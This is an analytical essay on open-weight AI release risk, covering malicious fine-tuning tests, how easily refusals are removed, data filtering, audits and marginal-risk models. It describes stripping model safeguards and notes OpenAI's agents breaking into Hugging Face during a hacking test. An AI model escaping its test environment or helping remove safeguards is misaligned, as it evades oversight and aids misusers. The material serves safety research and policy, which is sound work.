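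Slow harms are the hardest to learn about. Releasing a chatbot to a hundred million people for a month won't show how ten years of relying on it affects a child's writing, but neither will keeping it in a laboratory. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, suggests running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and finding ways to make adoption easier to reverse. For instance, a school system could introduce an AI tutor in some schools and keep teaching without it in others. The comparison schools would provide evidence and preserve the teaching methods that everyone might need to return to. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the regulator likewise chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it.

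Developers can also learn from one another's releases. If a rival has published a model of similar ability, a developer can wait and see how people misuse it. The second developer learns without releasing anything, but only because people are using the first model. Gans makes the same point about countries and warns that each has a reason to let others go first, so the world as a whole learns too little. A company that publishes an open-weight model and reports honestly on what went wrong gives its competitors valuable information for free.

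A developer can learn from a rival's model how people use the abilities that model has, but it learns little about abilities that appear for the first time in its own new model. To learn about those, the developer of an open-weight model has to make and test altered copies itself before releasing the weights.

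## Testing open weights before publication

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the refusals trained into them and leave out any filters that came with the model, and a serious misuser will do so. Before publishing the weights, a developer therefore has to test more than the version it plans to release. It has to find the most that a capable misuser could get from the weights after changing them.

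OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, which it published in August 2025, show how much altering a model can change its results. One test asked for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on this test. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy OpenAI had altered beat the experts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, who ran the tests for OpenAI, point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the makers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. Tse and colleagues add that a developer has to consider the range of versions other people might make, and that ordinary question-and-answer tests set only a lower limit on the worst case.

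### How a malicious fine-tuning test works

In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer trains its own model further for harmful tasks, as a misuser might, and measures how well it performs them.

Testing begins with choosing a harm that is severe and close enough to the model's abilities for extra training to matter. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological and hacking risks. It left out AI that improves itself, the third danger it tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

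The developer then decides what kind of misuser to assume. Zhang wants developers to write this down before the test starts, as medical researchers do with a trial plan, and proposes six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring result is due to a weak model or to the assumption of a weak misuser. OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a strong training system, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It also assumed that the team couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, since a team that could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

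The testers make at least two altered copies of the model. The first no longer refuses requests, which shows what the model can already do. The second gets further training in the chosen field, with tools that a misuser would have. Testing only the first copy may miss abilities that some specialised training would add.

Testers mostly measure skills that the harm requires, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, rather than carrying out the harm. They keep some tasks out of training and prevent the model from looking up the answers. OpenAI, for example, blocked the websites where it had found solutions to its hacking exercises. Testers also have to check that the altered copy is still competent. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that some alterations produce a model that agrees to everything but may have lost the ability to help.

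Finally, the testers compare the scores with those of human experts, the best closed models and other open models. The comparison with other open models helps show what publication would add to the tools people already have, which the next section covers.

The test creates a model more dangerous than the one the developer plans to publish. OpenAI didn't release its altered copies and described their training only in outline. A developer that runs such a test should guard the copies as closely as its most sensitive weights. It should also seal the test environment properly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

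Not every open-weight release needs this much testing. For example, a million-dollar test of a program that corrects punctuation would be wasteful. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against assessing open-weight models as a single class, because even the ten most downloaded differ substantially in capability and risk.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI compared its altered copies with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

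| Task | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of a biological threat | Above the experts' 20%, below o3, no clear difference from the three open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the experts' 54%, below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
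| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Below o3, clearly above the other open models |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit | About level with o3, roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Slightly better than the unaltered model, but within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, like every other model in the test |

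OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 because it had already judged o3 to be below "High", a level in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat that they couldn't get otherwise. If the altered gpt-oss is no better than o3, it should also be below High. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below High in both biology and hacking.

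Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from using a web browser, but neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking exercises, and the copy trained for hacking didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts. It usually failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of a program at home for flaws might be able to make that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

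OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open models that it hadn't altered, so it underestimated what people could already get from them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But it may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because it used fairly little specialised training data and simple tools. Wallace and colleagues admit both problems and conclude that the release may add a little to what open models can do in biology without advancing it much.

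A company that tests its own product also has a reason to stop looking for problems too soon. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's method, but it did not try to assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish it. The review is therefore good evidence that outsiders examined the test's design, but only weak evidence about the release.

### Tests of newer open models

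As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues still knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a published pre-release test of this kind (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Much of the 2026 evidence comes from outsiders, who often test a model once they can download it.

In a sealed environment, Anthropic tested how often Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Google's Chrome browser. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That difference is small enough to be chance. In another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

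Anthropic sells competing models and is campaigning for regulation, so it has reasons to stress the danger. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, had reported in late September that GLM-5.3 could automate such attacks at about Mythos's level. If the two reports are right, people can now download much the same hacking ability that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. Running it at a useful speed still takes a lot of computing power, which rules out most hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group or a government.

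RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, describes similar results in her field. Her team tested several open-weight models and found that they were quite comparable to the leading closed ones and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. An attacker would still have to get materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, so Guerra doesn't conclude that a biological attack is now easy. Testing how much a model helps across all these steps is very hard, so researchers rely on tests that each cover part of the process.

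### How well refusals survive

Refusal training often works well until someone alters the model. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, asked more than 130 models hundreds of questions that a terrorist planning an attack might ask. Open and closed models scored about the same, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100 for refusing. A copy altered to remove its refusals scored about 3, and every model altered this way failed the test.

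The score measures whether a model provides what a person asked for, not whether the person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence of terrorists using the models. Altered copies are common, though. In late September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories for models advertised as uncensored. 10a Labs had counted about 11,600 in March, but it used different criteria, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth.

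The refusals of newer and larger models are no more durable. The unaltered GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, but a copy that Anthropic altered refused only 6% of such requests.

Hossain and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on tamper resistance, which is how well safeguards built into a model's weights survive deliberate alteration. They tried nine kinds of alteration, with 40 variations of each, on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). An alteration counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge exam. They rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full, specific and convincing answer. Every model's worst (highest) score was above 0.74, including those of five versions of a single Llama model that other researchers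 had trained to resist misuse.

Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, a process called unlearning. They often report that the knowledge stays out through thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile retraining. When other teams test the same methods, the best hold for only several hundred steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

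### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Before training starts, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the text the model first learns from, to avoid having to remove it from the model later.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from all the text. For the others, the team removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. In the milder version, a small AI model trained on experts' labels checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. Checking the documents used less than 1% as much computing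 power as training.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the standard questions, so the team dropped the ones that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version that didn't show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

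The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Ordinary retraining on harmless text quickly undid the added safeguards but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

The 10,000 steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour per processor. That is one ten-thousandth of the smallest budget OpenAI assumed for a misuser. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, but argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in data and questions alone cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone knows yet whether the need for good data would hinder a misuser.

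Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when they could read the summary. They did worse when the team added a safeguard that disrupts how the model processes dangerous text, but no safeguard worked against supplied text combined with hostile retraining.

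How much this matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the information doesn't need a model to find it. But experts find things that beginners miss, and a model that knows the field may likewise search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea in large models.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had much less effect. The company cut several biology datasets by about half and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without those cuts. One likely reason is that halving the text on a subject still leaves the model plenty to learn from. Casper and colleagues say that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much they filtered.

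Filtering may work better in larger models than in the small ones O'Brien and colleagues trained. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and in the largest models it slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. Because they tested medicine rather than weapons, the results are evidence that broad filtering can scale up, but they don't show that it removes a particular danger.

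Results for specialised biology models are less encouraging. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that filtering a protein model's training data removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that the effect didn't necessarily survive further training. Biology models are also easier to retrain than the leading language models because they are smaller. The institute notes that some developers have cited filtering as a reason to publish weights.

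The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to help with a virus, and those facts come from a small share of its training text. It can be rude or go along with a harmful request without such facts, so removing rude text doesn't remove the rudeness. Hacking is also difficult to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

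Developers also use the word "filtering" for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves harm-specific detection for future training. That may be sensible for privacy and decency, but it should not count as a safeguard against weapons.

Broad filtering can also remove useful material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents, and a hospital laboratory that runs its own copy of a model may want some of the virology in them. A host can give verified users a library of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else. The publisher of an open-weight model can't treat users differently in this way, so it has to choose one level of knowledge for all of them.

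### What an auditor needs to see

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute says that curating the training data and running full-access audits matter most for open weights. Curating the data lowers the risk, and the audits measure what risk is left. In a full-access audit, outsiders get the model itself and can alter it, whereas in an ordinary outside test they only send it questions. The institute reasons that questions can't reveal what someone could do by modifying the model.

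The ranking is the best guess of the institute's researchers, who say future work could change it. They also helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so they aren't neutral about filtering. Their later result on protein models weakens the case for relying on filtering and strengthens the case for audits, because only retraining the model could have revealed that the filtering might not last.

The tests described above suggest what an auditor should ask for.

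| What the auditor needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The final or near-final weights, with permission to retrain them | Refusals can hide what the model knows |
| A written description of the misuser the developer had in mind | A weak imagined misuser produces a reassuring result |
| Computing power and time to match that misuser | Forty variations may succeed where one fails |
| The filtering rules and the amount of text removed | "We filtered the data" may mean half of one dataset |
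| The developer's own altered copies and all its results, including failed attempts | They show how hard the developer tried |
| Tasks that the model has never seen, with scores from human experts | A model can do well by having learned the answers, or by picking the longest one |

METR's review of gpt-oss was much more limited than this, because it examined OpenAI's method and not the model's full abilities. Reviewing a method takes less time and money, and a careful reviewer can catch a badly chosen comparison. But a reviewer who only reads about the training can't find out whether a better training run would have brought out stronger abilities.

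A developer worried that auditors will leak the weights can let them work on the developer's computers, which also saves small auditors from buying their own. A leak would matter most if the audit went badly, because otherwise the developer would publish the weights anyway. Audits also take time, and a company with little money may struggle to pay for one.

Anyone can run such tests after publication, as Hossain and colleagues did on 21 models and Anthropic did on a rival's. The results can inform a developer's next release, but they come too late to change the release that was tested.

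### What nobody can measure well yet

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that developers need to study open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Casper and colleagues give several reasons.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure a safeguard's resistance to removal. They report the number of training steps or examples it withstood, or the computing power or effort needed to remove it, and these measures can rank the same safeguards differently. A safeguard might withstand 10,000 training steps and still take a misuser only an afternoon to remove.

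Most studies also test safeguards only against further training. Researchers have hardly tested whether safeguards designed to resist tampering survive other changes, such as compressing the model or merging it with another. A safeguard that holds against one kind of change often fails against another, and nobody knows which tests a developer could safely skip. Testing every kind of change is impractical. The main experiment by Hossain and colleagues needed about 7,500 trials, and it covered only fairly small models.

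Results for one family of models may not apply to another, so a developer can't assume that its new model will behave like a competitor's. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into helpful assistants. That training seemed to have opposite effects on tamper resistance in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

The lack of a standard also makes it easier to cheat. If regulators accept any test a developer chooses, the developer can build a shallow safeguard to pass that test. Casper and colleagues list this as one danger of having no common tests. But developers can also train against a fixed public test, so auditors would need to keep some of their methods and tasks secret.

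### What a passed test does not show

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang quotes him and adds that Anthropic admitted the same month that, even after extensive tests, it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately funded state weapons programmes.

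Even a perfect test measures only what a model can do that day, because the programs around the weights, the training methods and the other available models keep improving. Casper and colleagues call the untapped ability in a model a "capability overhang", and cite research in which a little extra training and more reasoning time raised a model's results well above those its developer had advertised.

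The gpt-oss hacking tests show where such gains could come from. The altered copy often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon. Software that tracks progress and divides a job among several copies of the model might prevent some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues used only simple tools, and they cite earlier studies in which more elaborate ones improved results. They also mention combining gpt-oss with other models. These gains aren't guaranteed, since OpenAI also tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions and that didn't help.

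A developer can leave room for this growth:

tested ability + yearly gain × years of use < limit

Suppose an altered model scores 40 on a scale of dangerous ability, and the developer has decided never to publish a model that scores above 60. If better tools add 5 points a year, the model will reach the limit in four years. If people are likely to use the weights for six years, the developer should publish only a model that scores below 30 today.

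Nobody can predict the yearly gain well, and it probably comes in jumps. The formula can also be too strict. If other developers publish stronger models in the meantime, few misusers will bother to improve an old one, so its later gains add little danger. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this reasoning too much. If each developer publishes a model only slightly better than the last, the releases could together reach a dangerous level even though no single one looks like a big step.

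The developer can repeat its test on the published weights whenever tools improve markedly. A repeat should be cheaper because the tasks and the experts' scores already exist. If the result is much worse than the first, the developer can warn the people who need to prepare, and it can keep its next model hosted until they are ready.

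## Working out what a release adds to what is already available

Even if a developer finds that its model helps with something dangerous, publishing the weights makes nobody less safe when misusers can already get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a new model explains how to pick a common lock no better than ten older models that anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw the new model once it is released, but withdrawing it wouldn't protect anyone, because a burglar could use any of the other ten.

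The strongest argument against taking special care over unpatchable releases is probably that a release may add little marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Marginal risk is lower when there are better substitutes, meaning other routes to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

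Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate marginal risk. The assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily people could defend against the added harm, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

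Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One study had shown that open models could give accurate information about viruses that might cause a pandemic. But the same information was on the internet, and two other studies from 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to what a biological attack requires. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

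"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed two threats. It found that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers had used automated tools for this for many years and defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but that took skill. Once somebody has trained an open image model on a woman's photographs, a person with no skill can produce them on a laptop, and no host can refuse the request.

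The low rating for vulnerabilities applies only to the models of early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had managed to find vulnerabilities automatically with an open model. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By autumn 2026, GLM-5.3 could attack the Chrome browser about as well as Anthropic's Mythos. A developer therefore can't reuse an old rating for a new release.

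An estimate of marginal risk also can't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### The open-weights letter and its critics

The argument became a political dispute in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Eight days later a coalition led by NVIDIA and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. PPC Land reported 77 signatories on the day of publication, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 by 2 August.

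The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in open models, while a closed model can fail in ways nobody outside can detect. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

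The letter gives too little support for its claim about defenders. If attackers already have equally good models, a new release adds nothing for them, but it also adds little for defenders, who could usually use those models too. A release helps defenders much more than attackers only if attackers have routes to the capability that defenders lack. That is quite possible, since a government can steal weights and a small hospital can't. The demand for demonstrated harms is harder to defend for an unpatchable release, because the harm may first appear in a model that nobody can withdraw.

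The best evidence that defenders need open weights comes from the Hugging Face break-in, when hosted models refused to help the company's investigators. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the investigators had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves, and this also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

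Nobody ran the same investigation with hosted models that cooperated, so the case doesn't show how much time the open model saved. Commey also points out that a defender in this position needs its own copy of a model, but that the public doesn't need one. A power company could keep a vetted model that its developer never published, or a provider could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity it has checked. But a small organisation probably wouldn't be an approved responder, and it can use open weights without approval.

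The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argues that the greater risk at present is the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. It cites a January 2026 study that estimated that open models had more than 90% of closed models' capabilities. (Its commentary also wrongly names Claude as the attacker of Hugging Face. The agents were OpenAI's.) A gap this narrow only partly supports openness, because although restricting one open model achieves little, open models now have most of the abilities that made companies cautious about the closed ones.

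Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, gives the clearest rule. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, and he would normally let developers publish. A government should block a release only if it has clear evidence on two points:

- The release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already make it.
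- Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and would not just move access to another country or another distribution channel.

He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable. He accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open weights, and that a dangerous model's release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed his threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

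His rule puts the burden of proof on the government, and evidence about AI tends to arrive late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to harm. Waiting is riskier when the release that provides the data can't be undone. But a regulator allowed to block releases on suspicion could block almost any of them.

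Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. According to Quartz (2026), he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said protectionist bans would not address his most serious national security concerns. Anthropic wants to keep powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

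Anthropic also disputes the letter's optimism about defence. Amodei worries that capable models may help people quickly turn widely available materials into viruses that could cause a pandemic, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. He wants developers to test models for such risks before release.

Each side has money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest companies. The article described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally in warning about powerful open models. OpenAI signed the letter within days.

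The two positions overlap. Buytaert also wants developers to answer for their testing and release decisions, and the mandatory tests that Anthropic proposes would produce the evidence he asks for. The positions would probably differ when the tests are inconclusive, because Buytaert's rule would allow the developer to publish the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer gains less by holding weights back if open models soon catch up with closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap doesn't seem to be closing.

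How far open models lag varies by skill. They were about seven months behind on a test that asks models about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

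AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also have no defenders, unlike a well-protected real network. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it didn't try to get their best performance. The models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again.

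The open models were also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. V4-Pro did much worse than GLM-5.2 there, but an attacker may accept that because about 70 attempts with V4-Pro cost the same as one with Opus 4.6.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large gains in April. At first, open models still lagged. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was the strongest open model at hacking but was far behind the leading American models. By late September, though, GLM-5.3 seems to have reached about Mythos's level, about five months after the April gains and well within AISI's range.

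A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time of GLM-5.2's release scored 60. If closed models start improving faster, open models can stay 3.4 months behind while the gap in ability grows.

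These estimates suggest that a developer with a leading model can delay open access to its general abilities by about four months, and to its hacking abilities by four to seven months, before another developer's open weights offer much the same abilities. A longer delay would mostly hurt legitimate users. A company that wants to publish the weights of a model it has been hosting can also wait until open models have caught up.

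The lag partly depends on when a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to publish. If all of them waited another three months, the lag would grow by about three months. So the estimates measure what one developer can achieve by waiting alone, which is less than all of them could achieve by waiting together.

### Whom withholding delays

A single figure for the gap also fails to distinguish between groups of people. In a 2026 preprint, Commey considers the gap separately for skilled attackers, casual misusers and defenders, because withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Casual misusers mostly take what is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteers who can't or won't use the attackers' methods.

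Each group finds a substitute at a certain rate per year. A rate of 2 means that it takes half a year on average. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*), and this is the part of the capability that publication would add:

capability added = usefulness to the group × e^(−rate × years)

Commey's main example uses a rate of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the position after one year is as follows.

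| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Share of the capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | About 1 year | 39% |
| Defenders | About 1.4 years | 50% |
| Casual misusers | May never find one | Nearly 100% |

Withholding a model gives skilled attackers longer access than defenders, on average, exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. If attackers' rate of finding substitutes is 0.2 and defenders' is 1.5, the result reverses, and publication adds 82% of the capability for attackers but only 22% for defenders. Publishing a model that is five times as useful for attack as for defence may also help attackers more, even if they find substitutes much faster than defenders.

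In the table, casual misusers gain the most. This is the main weakness of the claim that "the bad guys already have it", which may be true of the most capable misusers but not of the rest. The gain to casual misusers is also a reason to keep refusals in an open-weight model, even though a skilled user can remove them. Commey assumes that refusals deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. They are worth including if the misuse they prevent outweighs the defensive work they obstruct and any other benefits lost.

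People may be able to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, which puts it out of reach for most casual misusers and most small defenders.

### The loss from weights that nobody can recall

Commey compares four policies. A developer can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start and then publish, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions. The value of each is

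value = yearly benefits − yearly harm, added up over time − one-time loss

Harm in later years counts for less. Yearly harm grows faster than the gap between attackers and defenders, so a large gap does disproportionate harm. The one-time loss covers only harm that comes from the permanence of the weights and isn't already in the yearly figures, because counting ordinary misuse twice would make open release look worse than it is. In arbitrary units, Commey sets this loss at 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access. The loss under controlled access can also be above zero, for example if somebody breaks into the provider.

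Suppose a hostile government already has an equivalent model. Withholding the new model then takes nothing from that government but may deprive defenders of it. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, a one-time loss of 0.38 is equivalent to losing about 0.13 every year. Publishing with safeguards is therefore better if the gains to defenders and other users exceed the harm from extra casual misuse by more than 0.13 a year.

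This shows where permanence enters the decision, but not how much it matters. Commey chose the 0.38, and a developer would have to estimate its own figure from tests and judgments about rare disasters. The 35% discount rate also matters, because it makes harm five years away count for only about 17% as much as the same harm now. That is steep for copies that may stay in use that long. The benefits shrink in the same way, but Commey never varies the rate, so we can't tell how sensitive the results are to it.

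### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can let selected defenders use a model before anyone else so that they can repair their systems. This works only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Commey gives the chance of success as

chance = D / (D + A) × (1 − e^(−(D + A) × *t*))

where *D* is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, *A* is the yearly rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. If *D* is 0.5 and *A* is 4, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time.

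| Defenders need, on average | Attackers find a substitute, on average, after | One-year head start succeeds | Unlimited head start succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% | 11% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 20% | 20% |
| 2 years | About 1 year | 26% | 34% |
| 5 months | About 1 year | 70% | 72% |

A longer head start barely helps in the first two rows, because the attackers almost certainly have a substitute by the end of the year. Helping defenders work twice as fast nearly doubles the chance of success. Commey therefore advises developers to tie the head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, not just to a date.

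The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in any later one. If they mostly depend on the next open release, the early weeks are safer than the formula assumes. If defenders need about five months on average and a comparable open model appears after four, the formula gives a four-month head start a 38% chance of success. The chance rises to 57% if attackers have no substitute until the four months are up. But the formula also leaves out repairs that don't work and recipients who leak the model, as a Mistral customer did, and both make a head start less useful.

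Good records of past head starts would help but are scarce. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to people who can fix them. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed them.

### Which policy comes out best

In Commey's main example, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards is slightly better than publishing with safeguards immediately. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted weights last. The 1.72 years shouldn't be taken as advice, because the calculation capped the head start at two years.

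Commey then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse occurs. Wider ranges for the inputs gave quite different results.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it is best | With wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then publication | 31.3% | About 24% |
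| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations and minimally restricted weights in 0.5%. These are shares of the combinations Commey chose to try, and the preprint's inputs are illustrative, not estimated from data. The table's 43.6% for publishing with safeguards is therefore not the probability that doing so is right.

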